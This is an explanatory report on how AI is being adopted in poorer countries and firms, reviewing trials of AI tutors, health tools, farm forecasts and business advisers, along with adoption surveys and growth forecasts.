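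South Korea and Japan are also unusually favorable cases, because both are rich, nearly everyone there is online, and their languages have plenty of training text. Evidence from poorer countries is thinner but points in the same direction. Between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, the share of people using AI rose by 32 percent in Mongolia, 31 percent in Laos and 25 percent in Cambodia, compared with 18 percent in the Global South as a whole. The test Microsoft uses to track progress covers 14 languages but not Mongolian, Lao or Khmer, so it doesn't measure how much the models improved in those languages.

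A country can also remain far behind even when use grows fast from a low base. In Thailand, use grew by 36 percent over the same period, but only from about 9 percent to 12.4 percent. It reached 13.4 percent in the second quarter of 2026, when Singapore's rate was 64.3 percent.

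## AI where teachers, doctors and farm advisers are scarce

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD, according to Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Training a physician takes almost a decade. The World Bank's best argument for leapfrogging is based on shortages like this one, since AI may supply some expertise sooner than training can.

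AI can help teachers, doctors and farm advisers without doing every part of their jobs. It can save time for the experts a country already has. In a Brazilian experiment, software graded essays and gave feedback, so teachers spent more time discussing writing with their students, who then did better on a college entrance exam. AI can also let people with less training take on some tasks. A junior farm adviser with a phone, for example, may be able to identify a pest that only an agronomist could have identified before.

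AI should help most where experts are scarcest. Low-income countries have about one radiologist per million people, compared with 104 in high-income countries. Software that reads X-rays could therefore add far more in Malawi than in Germany, although people would still have to take the X-rays and treat the patients.

### Small AI

Many of these services are examples of small AI, which the World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026) describes as "practical, affordable solutions that run on everyday devices". Some use a model small enough to run on a phone without an internet connection. One is Nuru, an app that diagnoses crop disease from a photo of a leaf and has proved more accurate than agricultural extension officers. Others use a large model in a data center but require only a basic phone. Ask Viamo Anything, for example, answers spoken questions over an ordinary phone call, so the caller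 doesn't need a smartphone or the ability to read.

Small models are improving quickly. In 2022, the smallest model about as capable as the first ChatGPT had 540 billion parameters, or internal values. By 2024, the smallest such model had 3.8 billion, few enough to fit on a phone. Small models still do worse than large ones on complicated tasks and fail more often in unfamiliar conditions.

### A mathematics tutor in Ghana

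Rori is a mathematics tutor on WhatsApp. It has more than 500 short lessons, many scripted, and uses language models for parts of the conversation. Rising Academies, a network of schools, developed it and tested it in its schools in Ghana. Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues followed about 1,000 students in grades 3 to 9 at 11 schools for eight months (*Effective and Scalable Math Support*, 2024). Students at some schools used Rori for two half-hour sessions a week during study hall, while those at the others had only their normal mathematics lessons.

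Henkel and colleagues compared how much scores improved among students with Rori and students without it. The estimated difference was about 0.36 standard deviations, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to the 64th. Running Rori costs about $5 per student.

The World Bank equates this gain with about a year of learning. Elsewhere it counts one standard deviation as at least 4.7 years of ordinary schooling in poorer countries, which would make Rori's effect at least 1.7 years. These figures are large partly because students in many of these schools learn so little in a normal year.

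The students who used Rori also got an extra hour of mathematics a week, and spending that hour on a printed workbook might have produced some of the same gain. With only 11 schools in the study, a few good teachers could also have affected the result.

Later evidence is positive but weaker. A review of six studies of AI tutoring in five countries, including the one in Ghana, found an average gain of 0.12 standard deviations, a third of Rori's. The World Bank warns that even this may be too high, because the published studies are few and small. In one of them, Turkish students who practiced with an ordinary chatbot did worse on a later exam than students who never had one. A version with safeguards against giving away answers largely avoided this harm.

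*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM team at Google and the education company Eedi, 2025) describes a British trial with 165 students in which students did at least as well with an AI tutor as with a human one. But expert human tutors checked every AI message before students saw it, and approved 76 percent with little or no editing. This arrangement could make a tutor more productive, but a school with no tutors could not use it.

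### Monsoon forecasts in India

The average farm in the Indian state of Telangana covers one hectare, and the monsoon brings 80 percent of the year's rain, according to NBER's *Weather Forecasts and Farming Practices in India*. Farmers must decide how much to plant before they know when the rain will start. For *Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation*, Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 250 villages to receive a forecast, insurance or neither. The forecast group had 497 households in 100 villages.

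The effect of a forecast depends on what the farmer expected. Suppose a forecast says the monsoon will probably start on June 15. That is bad news for a farmer who expected it on June 5, who should plant less or choose a different crop, but good news for one who expected it on June 25, who can invest more. Average spending may barely change even if both make better decisions, so Burlig and colleagues analyzed the two kinds of farmer separately.

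Farmers who received good news spent up to a third more on their farms, according to the World Bank, while others saved up to $560 each. Insurance also encouraged farmers to invest, but it didn't help them judge whether it was a good season to do so.

The World Bank calls the forecast an AI system, but J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India* attributes it to "recent advances in weather modeling" at the Potsdam Institute in Germany. So the trial mainly shows that farmers can use a good forecast, whatever method produced it. The institute's forecast predicts the start of the monsoon about 40 days ahead and was right about 73 percent of the time in tests on the past fifty years. It has been right in each of the past ten years, so the trial could not show how farmers fare after a wrong forecast.

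In May and June 2025, India's agriculture ministry texted monsoon forecasts that did use AI to about 38 million farmers in 13 states, according to Precision Development's *Monsoon onset forecast dissemination to farmers in India kharif 2025*. The forecasts came two to four weeks before the rain, which gave farmers less time to change their plans than in Telangana, so the benefit per farmer may be smaller. The state of Odisha introduced part of the service in randomly chosen areas so that researchers could measure its effects.

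### Text messages for pregnant women in Kenya

PROMPTS, a service of the Kenyan nonprofit Jacaranda Health, texts advice and appointment reminders to pregnant women and new mothers. Women can also text questions to a help desk, which sorts them by urgency, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Impact of a Digital Health Platform on Maternal and Newborn Care*. The service now answers questions with UlizaLlama, a Swahili version of Meta's open-weight model Llama.

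Researchers randomly assigned 40 health facilities in eight counties to offer PROMPTS or not, and recruited 6,139 pregnant women. Women at facilities that offered PROMPTS knew more about pregnancy and were more likely to seek routine care. The gains were small, less than a tenth of a standard deviation on most measures. The trial measured knowledge and care, not deaths. It also tested the whole service at once, so its results don't separate the effect of AI from that of simple reminders.

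PROMPTS had about 750,000 users at the time of the trial and has now enrolled more than 3 million. It reached them through local governments and public health facilities in 23 counties, according to the Rockefeller Foundation. Jacaranda is also adapting it for Kano State in Nigeria, where eHealth Africa is helping to run a pilot with 25,000 mothers. Women in the pilot also sign up at health facilities.

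### Screening eyes and lungs

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness, which early treatment can often prevent. A nurse can photograph the eye, and AI can decide whether the patient needs a specialist. If a specialist can see s patients a day and the software refers a share r of the people screened, the specialist can cover

s / r

people a day. With 40 appointments and a 10 percent referral rate, that is 400 people instead of 40.

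When clinics in Thailand tried Google Health's system, it rejected more than 20 percent of the nurses' photos because the clinics' lighting differed from the lighting in its training images. If a clinic also refers everyone whose photo is rejected to the specialist, r rises from 10 to 28 percent, and the specialist can cover only 143 people. In practice the specialists were far away, so nurses looked at the patients' written histories and sent home those who seemed unlikely to have the disease. But a later Thai study of nearly 8,000 patients, published in 2022, found the system about as accurate as retina specialists.

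Other trials have gone well. The World Bank reports that AI let clinics in Bangladesh screen 39.5 percent more patients a day. In Rwanda, about 52 percent of patients who got an immediate result from AI went to the specialist, compared with about 40 percent of those who waited for a human to read the image. The Indian state of Tamil Nadu now uses AI for large-scale eye screening.

The value of AI in tuberculosis screening depends heavily on the equipment a clinic already has. An Indian government assessment in Maharashtra found that software read chest X-rays more accurately and more cheaply than radiologists. In Nigeria, mobile health camps had to pay for portable X-ray machines as well as software. By adding both to a simple symptom check, the camps found only eight more cases, and screening became much more expensive.

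Screening also creates work for laboratories. Cough Against TB, an Indian app that analyzes the sound of a cough, flagged nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. If 10 people in a group of 1,000 have the disease, and an app flags 9 of them but also 20 percent of the healthy people, a laboratory has to test 207 people to find those 9.

### A second opinion for health workers

Giving health workers general medical advice is harder for AI than reading an X-ray. In Kenya, clinical officers with a three-year diploma provide much of the primary care. Agweyu and colleagues randomly assigned 52 of them to use a tool that checked their notes with GPT-4o and 51 to work without it. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025. The model cost about 4 cents per patient.

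Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of the patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0 percent of the others. Adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. The trial therefore did not show that the tool helped patients recover, though the tool may have had a modest benefit.

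Experts who reviewed the records of 2,000 visits more often judged the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had used the tool. An earlier comparison of nearly 40,000 visits to the same company's clinics, also based on records, had found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors with the tool. Better decisions may do little for short-term recovery because most patients get better anyway. Some benefits would also take longer than 14 days to appear. In Michigan Public (2026), a clinical officer says she would have missed a baby's heart defect without the tool.

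Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, ran a stricter test at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. For each of 660 patients, one of 21 health workers wrote a care plan and then revised it after reading a language model's suggestions. A physician independently examined the same patient, treated them, and then rated both versions of the plan without knowing which was which. The table shows how often each would have ordered three common tests.

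| | Patients with symptoms and a positive test | Health worker alone | Health worker with AI | Physician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 2.6% | 54.4% | 50.4% | 24.0% |
| Urinary tract infection | 4.2% | 7.6% | 11.6% | 4.0% |
| Anemia | 10.9% | 9.1% | 14.5% | 4.5% |

The AI led health workers to drop some needless malaria tests but to add anemia and urine tests. The 27 additional anemia tests would have found one case, and the 15 additional urine tests would also have found one. The physicians missed most cases of anemia too, so their decisions are an imperfect standard. At about 50 cents each, the extra urine tests might be worth the money, but the AI was poor at identifying which patients needed testing.

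The health workers liked the advice and said it improved care for 95 percent of patients, but they were not good at judging it. About 53 percent of all the suggested changes would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, and the share was only 58 percent among the changes the workers adopted. This is a serious problem for the World Bank's argument, because the less trained workers who have the most to gain from expert advice are also the least able to notice when it is wrong. When AI reads an X-ray or analyzes a cough, a laboratory test can catch the error.

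Academic doctors who read the notes of 59 selected patients preferred the AI-assisted versions, but the physicians who had met the patients saw no clear improvement. Studies that rely on doctors reading records may therefore make AI tools look better than they are.

### Why models misfire away from home

A model learns from examples, so it can fail when conditions differ from those in its examples. Researchers linked to Oxford trained a model on British hospital records to identify patients with COVID-19. It did much worse at two hospitals in Vietnam, where patients differed in age and in the diseases they had. Language causes similar problems, even within one country. Replacing one key word of formal Arabic with its Egyptian equivalent cut a leading model's accuracy from 94 to about 65 percent.

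The cheapest way to adapt a model is to give it better instructions, including local treatment guidelines and facts such as whether it is malaria season, but this may not be enough. Abaluck and colleagues had tested and revised their instructions at length, partly to keep the model from recommending too many medical tests, and it still did. Giving it the physicians' more expert notes on the patients' symptoms improved its advice on tests only a little.

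Developers can also train an existing model further on local examples, as Jacaranda did for Swahili. This costs far less than building a model from scratch, and a small model adapted this way can beat a much larger one at a narrow task, as one did at detecting hate speech on Nigerian Twitter. But someone has to collect and label the examples, test the model where people will use it, and check it again as conditions change. The World Bank doubts that companies will do this for languages whose speakers have little money to spend, so it wants governments to share data and help pay for computing power.

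Sometimes the surroundings need to change instead of the model. A clinic that can darken a room will get better photos of the retina without new software.

### How much evidence there is

Very few studies measure whether medical AI helps patients in poor countries. The World Bank cites a review that found nearly 10,000 studies of AI-based health interventions. Only 57 of them tested a tool for frontline care with real patients and staff in places with few resources, and only 17 of those measured its effect on health or on the quality, quantity or cost of care. The Bank reports those 17 as 0.2 percent of articles on AI in health care. That percentage slightly overstates the lack of evidence, because the review also excluded studies of hospital specialists and of well-equipped clinics in rich countries.

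OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, and today's models are much more capable, so the disappointing result in Kenya doesn't show that a newer model would fail. But a better model would not remove every obstacle. In the trial, experts reviewed the advice behind 1,000 serious warnings and judged 92 percent of it safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20 percent of cases.

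Successful pilots often don't expand. AI4D's *Getting to scale* notes that far fewer health projects reach national scale than show promise in pilots, and it is studying PROMPTS as one that has grown. A pilot usually has outside money and attentive staff, while a national service needs a permanent budget and someone to repair it. Screening more people can also send hospitals more patients than they can treat.

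### Replacing institutions or relying on them

The monsoon forecasts come closest to leapfrogging, because a text message can reach a farmer whom no adviser visits, and the farmer can act on it without further help. But the ministry needed millions of farmers' phone numbers, and the farmers had to trust its messages.

The other services rely more on existing institutions. Students used Rori in school during a supervised study period. PROMPTS tells women when to go to a clinic, which helps only if the clinic is open and staffed. Eye screening prevents blindness only if somebody treats the patients it identifies. In these cases AI can make a weak institution more useful, but it can't do much where none exists.

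AI can reduce the number of experts a country needs for a given service. The best candidates so far are narrow tasks with a clear next step, such as reading an X-ray before a laboratory test. There is less evidence that a health worker with a chatbot can do a physician's job.

The users and their governments stand to gain most from these services, because AI companies earn little from them. At 4 cents a patient, 10 million consultations would bring in only $400,000. Prices may rise, because firms are selling access to language models below cost to win customers, according to the World Bank. Jacaranda is less exposed to a price increase than the Kenyan clinics that relied on GPT-4o, because it runs an open-weight model on its own server.

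## AI in small and large firms

Almost 90 percent of workers in low-income and lower-middle-income countries work in businesses with fewer than ten people, according to the World Bank, and more than half of workers there are self-employed. Few of these businesses can afford a marketing consultant. A chatbot that can do part of the consultant's job might help weak firms catch up with strong ones. But business owners have to judge the chatbot's advice, as the health workers in Kano did, and a trial in Kenya suggests that bad judgment can leave weaker firms worse off.

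### An AI business adviser in Kenya

For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) recruited 640 small business owners through Facebook advertisements. Their businesses included food stalls, farms, clothes shops and internet cafes. The typical owner was 26 and had been in business for a year. About half had finished college, and the average profit was about 20,000 shillings a month, or roughly $130.

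The researchers gave 322 randomly chosen owners an AI adviser on WhatsApp that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The other 318 owners received a standard business training guide. The researchers instructed the model to tailor its advice to small Kenyan firms. If an owner asked how to raise money, for example, it would suggest relatives or a *chama*, an informal savings group, instead of venture capital. Each answer offered three to five suggestions. Only one owner who received the guide mentioned it when later describing changes to the business.

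Otis and colleagues surveyed the owners three times before the trial and four times in the two months after it began. They combined weekly and monthly revenue and profit into one index, y, and divided the owners into a stronger and a weaker half by their earlier results. In simplified form, they estimated

y = a + bT + dH + c(T × H) + controls + error.

T is 1 for owners with the AI adviser, and H is 1 for owners in the stronger half. The effect of AI is b on weaker businesses and b + c on stronger ones, so a positive c means that AI widens the gap between them.

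On average, the AI adviser made no clear difference. The estimated effect was a gain of 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a loss of 0.06 to a gain of 0.16. The estimates differed by type of business, with a loss of 0.09 among weaker businesses and a gain of 0.19 among stronger ones. In the later journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, weaker businesses did nearly 10 percent worse because of the adviser, and stronger ones may have done over 15 percent better.

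Suppose a weaker business earns 10,000 shillings a month and a stronger one earns 30,000. With changes of that size, they would earn 9,000 and 34,500, so the stronger business would earn 3.8 times as much as the weaker one, up from 3 times.

The weaker half's loss is more certain than the stronger half's gain. Corrected for multiple tests, the p-value (the probability of a result at least this large if AI had no effect) was 0.02 for the loss and 0.09 for the gain. The difference between the halves had a corrected p-value of 0.02 to 0.03, and the researchers had announced in advance that they would test for it.

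### Same advice, different choices

Stronger and weaker owners asked about similar things, from crop pests to customers who didn't pay their debts. Otis and colleagues trained a program to guess from an owner's questions whether the owner was in the stronger or weaker half, and it was right 49 percent of the time, no better than chance. Both groups also received similar advice. Owners got about 24 suggestions each on average, but the two groups appear to have acted on different ones.

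In the control group, 39 percent of weaker owners mentioned cutting prices or advertising, and access to the adviser raised this share by about 12 percentage points. A discount reduces income if it doesn't bring in enough new customers. Stronger owners more often described changes that suited their business. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, describes an internet cafe that began renting out gaming accessories and a car wash that sold cold sodas to waiting customers.

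The researchers conclude that the stronger owners had better judgment. That is plausible, but they looked for the explanation after seeing the results, and stronger owners may also have had more money to try good ideas. Two months may be too short for advertising to pay off. 38 percent of the control group had already been using ChatGPT at least once a week, so the trial partly compared one chatbot with another.

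### Trials since then

GPT-4 was released in March 2023, and newer models are much more capable. A better model could ask for an owner's sales figures and warn that a discount would lose money. If poor judgment caused the losses in Kenya, such a model might prevent similar ones. A trial in Tanzania, registered in July 2026, should provide further evidence. *The Effects of Voice-Based Digital Training and Generative AI on the Self-Employed* (Bhattacharya, Roessler and Tibanywana, 2026) tests a spoken AI adviser, which could reach people who read poorly, and surveys participants after six months.

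Another recent trial involved much stronger firms. Kim, Kim and Koning (2026), in *Mapping AI into Production*, studied 515 high-growth start-ups and told some of them how other firms had reorganized their work around AI. Compared with the rest, those start-ups found 44 percent more uses for AI, were 18 percent more likely to gain paying customers and had 1.9 times as much revenue. They also sought about 40 percent less outside investment, which could matter in countries where borrowing is difficult.

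Even among ambitious start-ups, the information mostly raised the best results, with the largest revenue gains at the 90th percentile and above. The trial tested information about AI rather than access to it, and the results suggest that many capable firms don't know where AI would help them.

Training may help ordinary firms too. The World Bank reports that a Czech program of training, peer learning and exposure to AI tools raised adoption by 26 percent and helped firms grow. In *Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (2026), students who practiced with AI scored 67.6 percent on their business plans, while those who did not scored 60.5 percent. But only 52 students took part, and a better plan may not lead to a profitable business.

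AI may also help inexperienced people start a business, even if it does less to help them run it well. The research review *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026) cites a study in which AI encouraged people, especially those without managerial experience, to start businesses.

### Why equal workers need not mean equal firms

In many workplaces, AI has helped the weakest workers most. In the best-known study, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed customer support agents whose company gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies during chats with customers. Agents solved 15 percent more problems an hour on average, and new and less skilled agents gained most. The assistant was trained on past conversations, so it could pass on the best agents' habits to beginners.

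Other studies have found similar leveling. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, AI made customer service faster. Customers rated weaker agents higher than before but the best agents lower. They were no less likely to come back with the same problem, so the higher ratings may reflect more pleasant conversations rather than better solutions. In a study of taxi drivers that the World Bank cites, an AI navigation system reduced the productivity gap between skilled and unskilled drivers by 14 percent.

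Rembrand Koning, who worked on both the Kenyan trial and the start-up trial, attributes the difference to what people do with the AI's answer. In Charter's *Who does AI help the most*, he points out that in many of the leveling studies the answer becomes the finished work, perhaps after some editing. A beginner can send a good reply without knowing how to write one, but a shop owner who asks how to earn more still has to choose among the AI's ideas and carry one out.

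Even where AI makes workers more equal, it can make firms less equal, because firms differ in whether they adopt it. Suppose two firms each employ five beginners, who each solve 2 problems an hour, and five experts, who each solve 3. Each firm solves 25 problems an hour. One firm then buys an AI assistant that raises each beginner's output to 2.6 and does nothing for experts. Its workers are now more equal, but it solves 28 problems an hour while its competitor still solves 25.

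Firms with better records and managers are likely to gain more from AI. A company with thousands of stored conversations can train an assistant on how its best customer service agents work, while a firm with two agents has few conversations to train it on. A ready-made assistant that any firm could buy would reduce this advantage.

### Which firms use AI

The World Bank's survey of firms in the United States and six developing countries also shows how AI use varies with firm size. The table gives the share of firms that had recently used AI in two ways.

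| | Firms with 5–19 workers | Firms with 20 or more |
|---|---|---|
| United States: chatbots | 24% | 51% |
| United States: agents or automated processes | 14% | 42% |
| Six developing countries: chatbots | 17% | 27% |
| Six developing countries: agents or automated processes | 8% | 14% |

In the United States, firms with 20 or more workers were about twice as likely as smaller ones to use a chatbot but three times as likely to use agents or automation. The size gaps were smaller in the developing countries, mainly because their larger firms used AI much less than larger American firms, while their small firms were closer to small American firms. Much of any catch-up in AI use would therefore have to come from these countries' medium-sized and large firms.

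AI use varied widely between countries. Firms in Kenya and Nigeria reported using AI about as much as American firms, while rates were lower in India, Jordan, Mexico and Thailand.

In rich countries, small firms are adopting AI quickly but from a low level. Across the OECD, the share of all firms using AI rose from 8.7 percent in 2023 to 20.2 percent in 2025 (OECD 2026). *SME AI adoption gap widens*, published by the international small-business organization ICSB, gives the figures by firm size.

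| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Small firms | 7.0% | 17.5% |
| Medium-sized firms | 13.6% | 29.5% |
| Large firms | 30.4% | 52.1% |
| Gap between large and small (points) | 23.4 | 34.6 |
| Large ÷ small | 4.3 | 3.0 |

In rich countries, the gap in AI use between large and small firms grew in percentage points, but the ratio of large firms' use to small firms' use fell, so small firms may be catching up. By that ratio measure, they are doing better than the Global South, where AI use has not clearly risen relative to the Global North.

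The gap also varies by country. Larger firms are 1.67 times as likely as smaller ones to use AI in the United States but 4.72 times as likely in Italy, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *The SME AI adoption blueprint*.

The American figures are lower than the World Bank's because the US Census Bureau also counts the smallest firms. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 17 to 20 percent of American firms used AI (U.S. Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). The share was 37 percent among firms with at least 250 employees (Digital Watch, *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*). By August 2026, about a fifth of the smallest firms used AI (Poleg, *AI adoption by firm size*).

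### Using a chatbot or reorganizing the work

Surveys that ask whether a firm uses AI favor large firms. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, notes that a firm with many employees is more likely to have somebody who uses AI, even if it matters little to the business. If each worker has a probability p of using AI, independently of the others, the chance that a firm with n workers has at least one user is

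1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a firm counts as an AI adopter when at least one worker uses AI, and each worker independently has a 5 percent chance of using it, the chance that the firm counts as an adopter is 23 percent with 5 workers and over 99 percent with 100. Workers in both firms are equally likely to use AI. For this reason, Allen says, adoption rates alone can't show whether AI favors large firms or helps small ones compete.

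Most firms still use AI in only a few parts of the business. In the United States, 57 percent of the firms that use AI do so in three or fewer business functions, such as sales or IT (*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 2026). In the euro area, only 7 percent of firms describe their use as significant (*Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress*, Cyprus Mail, 2026).

Small firms mostly buy ready-made tools. In an OECD survey of about 2,000 small and medium-sized firms in 12 countries, 61 percent used AI but 76 percent were at an early stage, according to Inc. Arabia's *OECD Report*. The survey reached firms through online platforms, so its participants were more digital than most. *Adopted Not Embedded* (2026) found a similar pattern among 3,072 women entrepreneurs in 66 poorer countries, nearly two thirds of whom had education beyond secondary school. Many had adopted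 AI and found it valuable, but few had built it into the way they worked.

Many surveys count firms as AI users whether they use AI for a single task or reorganize their work around it, as factory owners eventually did with electric motors. A shop owner who asks a chatbot to write an advertisement may save an hour, while a shop that lets AI track stock, place orders and answer customers may be able to serve twice as many people with the same staff.

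### Do old systems hold large firms back?

Start-ups have an advantage because they don't have to fit AI into an existing organization. The business researchers Thomas Davenport and Jeffrey Shay also stress this advantage, MIT Sloan reports. Cloud computing, too, benefited young British firms more than older ones.

The strongest evidence that age is a handicap is the early loss of productivity at older American plants that adopted AI. McElheran, Yang and colleagues found that about half of that loss was associated with the plants abandoning management practices that had worked well, such as tracking performance and setting targets. Among younger plants, those that used more AI had about 2 percent higher growth in productivity per worker between 2017 and 2021. These figures predate chatbots, which are much easier to install than a system that controls a production line.

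Large firms have advantages that can outweigh the drawbacks of their age. Suppose a camera system that spots faulty parts costs $200,000 to train. The training costs 2 cents a part for a factory that makes 10 million parts, and $2 a part for one that makes 100,000. McElheran and colleagues found that when one plant in a company used AI, the company's other plants became more productive, perhaps by as much as 40 percent. A firm with a single plant can't benefit this way, though the estimate is very large and applies only to some firms.

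Established firms also differ greatly in how much they adopt AI. In a two-year study that MIT Sloan describes, an academic medical center ended up using 141 AI tools across the organization, while a law firm ended up using three. Both had similar technology and work equally suited to AI, but the medical center gave its staff much more support for experimenting.

Evidence from the euro area suggests that larger firms lead in AI adoption, as do younger ones, particularly those founded around or after late 2022. Small, old firms may therefore have the worst prospects, because they have legacy systems but lack the cash or staff to replace them.

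### Does AI make old software cheaper to replace?

AI writes code quickly, which could help large firms replace their legacy systems. In one trial that the World Bank cites, programmers with an early AI assistant finished a task in 56 percent less time. If replacing legacy systems becomes cheap enough, latecomers will lose the advantage of starting without them.

However, faster coding doesn't speed up everything else in proportion. The economist Mert Demirer and colleagues found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, according to MIT Sloan. People still have to decide what the software should do, check it and get others to use it.

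Suppose a bank expects to pay $10 million to replace its old accounts system. Writing the new code costs $3 million, and the other $7 million goes to working out what the old system does, moving the data, testing and retraining staff. If AI cuts the cost of coding by two thirds, the project still costs $8 million. If AI also halves the other costs, the total falls to $4.5 million. So the savings depend mostly on whether AI can read the old code, document it and test its replacement.

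Small firms can use the same coding tools. A shop that could never afford custom software may now be able to afford a simple inventory system. It has no old system to replace, so coding may be most of the job. AI coding could help both the bank and the shop, and it is not obvious which will gain more.

### Do firms that use AI grow faster?

Most studies of rich countries find modest gains so far. The World Bank cites a study of 12,000 European firms in which AI adoption raised productivity per worker by 4 percent on average between 2019 and 2024. AI News (2026) reports on a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, in which over 90 percent said AI had not measurably changed how many people their firms employed in the past three years.

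*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a study by Census Bureau researchers, found that American firms using AI in more parts of the business tended to perform better commercially. The study can't show how much of the difference AI caused, since successful firms also have more money to spend on it.

The World Bank reports that AI in China raised productivity most in large firms and in those that were already productive. This agrees with the trials in Kenya and among start-ups. Agreement across three such different settings makes it more likely that AI currently widens gaps between firms, although the Chinese studies are not experiments.

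### Are industries becoming more concentrated?

Tania Babina and colleagues studied American companies in the 2010s and found that those investing more in AI grew faster, mainly by developing new products. The largest companies gained most, and industries that invested more in AI became more concentrated, meaning their largest firms took a bigger share of sales. This pattern may not continue, because AI in the 2010s was expensive and needed specialists, whereas anyone can now rent a better model for a few dollars.

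Adoption rates give a rough idea of how much small firms would have to gain from AI to keep up with large ones. A group's average gain is the share of its firms that use AI multiplied by the average gain per user. In the OECD figures for 2025, 52.1 percent of large firms and 17.5 percent of small ones used AI. If AI raises sales by 4 percent at the large firms that use it, large firms as a group gain about 2 percent, and small firms that use it would have to gain about 12 percent for their group to match that. If the large firms' adoption rate were only 1.67 times that of small firms, as in the United States, small firms using AI would need to gain about 7 percent. The required gain will keep falling if small firms continue to catch up in adoption, but matching the large firms' adoption rate won't be enough if small firms use AI less deeply.

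New firms could also reduce concentration. Allen cites research that found that the number of new AI-related businesses in the United States jumped in 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared. But *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (2026) finds that the increase in new ventures came mainly from people working alone, while the most successful ventures still tended to have teams. Unless some of these one-person businesses grow, they will take little market share from the largest firms.

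## Growth forecasts and the service exporters India and the Philippines

A country's gain from AI depends on how much of its work AI can do, what share of its businesses use it, and how much each user gains. Many growth forecasts multiply these three numbers, and the main ones predict that AI will add more to growth in rich countries than in poor ones. India and the Philippines don't fit this pattern well. Both are lower-middle-income countries, but millions of their people do office work for foreign companies, and AI could make that work more productive or replace it.

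### The standard formula

Economists usually calculate

gain in productivity = adoption × exposure × gain per task.

Adoption here means the share of exposed work (work that AI could do or speed up) in which people use AI. The gain per task is how much more they get done when they use it. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Rich economy | Poor economy |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | 40% | 15% |
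| Exposure | 35% | 18% |
| Gain per task | 30% | 30% |
| Gain in productivity | 4.2% | 0.8% |

AI is equally helpful on each task in both economies, yet the rich one gains about five times as much. The poor economy would gain 1.6 percent if it had the rich economy's exposure but kept its own adoption rate, and 2.2 percent if it had the rich economy's adoption rate but kept its own exposure. Each gain is a one-time rise in the level of productivity. If the gains take ten years to arrive, they add about 0.4 percentage points a year to growth in the rich economy and 0.08 in the poor one.

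The best-known cautious forecast, by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, uses lower numbers for the United States. Acemoglu estimated that about 20 percent of American work is exposed to AI, that AI will be worth using in about 23 percent of that work within ten years, and that it will cut costs there by a little over 14 percent. Multiplying these figures gives a gain of about 0.66 percent over the decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used a similar method with more generous assumptions and forecast up to 1 percentage point a year, or roughly 10 percent over a decade. By comparison, computers and the internet added 1 to 1.5 points a year to American productivity growth between 1995 and 2005, according to Chaar and colleagues.

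### Exposure in rich and poor countries

Estimates of the share of jobs exposed to AI vary with the definition of exposure, but all are much higher in richer countries than in poorer ones. *The Global Impact of AI*, by Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025) at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), reports that up to 60 percent of jobs are highly exposed in advanced economies, compared with 42 percent in emerging markets and 26 percent in low-income countries. The World Bank uses a narrower definition and finds that about a third of jobs in high-income countries are exposed to generative AI, and about half that share in low- and middle-income countries.

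To estimate exposure, researchers divide each occupation into tasks and ask experts, or a language model, which tasks AI could do or speed up. A high score doesn't mean that a job will disappear, because AI may take over the paperwork and leave workers more time for customers. Chaar and colleagues point out that American scores may overstate exposure in poor countries, where farming relies more on manual labor and employs fewer engineers.

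Counting jobs can also understate the potential gains. Suppose 18 percent of a poor country's workers have jobs exposed to AI and earn twice as much as everyone else. They would earn about 31 percent of all wages, so AI could affect a much larger share of the economy than of jobs. In Kenya, according to the World Bank, knowledge-intensive services such as finance and IT provided only 2 percent of jobs but 19 percent of growth between 2006 and 2019.

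### What the formula leaves out

The formula compares an economy before AI with the same economy after it has adjusted, so it leaves out the early losses many firms suffer while they reorganize. It also leaves out new products and scientific discoveries, which may matter more in the long run than doing existing tasks faster.

Scarce expertise is a more serious omission for poor countries. The formula weights each task by how much of it the economy already does. A country with almost no radiologists does almost no radiology, so software that reads X-rays barely affects its forecast, even if it brings the service to millions of people. Chaar and colleagues acknowledge that AI could help most where experts are scarce, and that their framework doesn't capture this. They also mention that AI could help less where labor is cheap, because employers have less reason to automate.

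Finally, the formula treats each country in isolation. Malaysia and Vietnam can earn money from the AI boom by exporting electronics, whether or not their own firms use AI. India can gain or lose customers because of how a bank in New York uses AI.

### How the forecasts compare

Chaar and colleagues estimate that lower exposure alone would make the productivity gain about 40 percent smaller in low-income countries than in high-income ones, and about 25 percent smaller in lower-middle-income countries. If a high-income country gained 4.2 percent, this difference in exposure would reduce the gain to about 2.5 percent in a low-income country and 3.2 percent in a lower-middle-income one. Lower adoption would reduce the gains further, but Chaar and colleagues don't estimate the combined effect for these countries.

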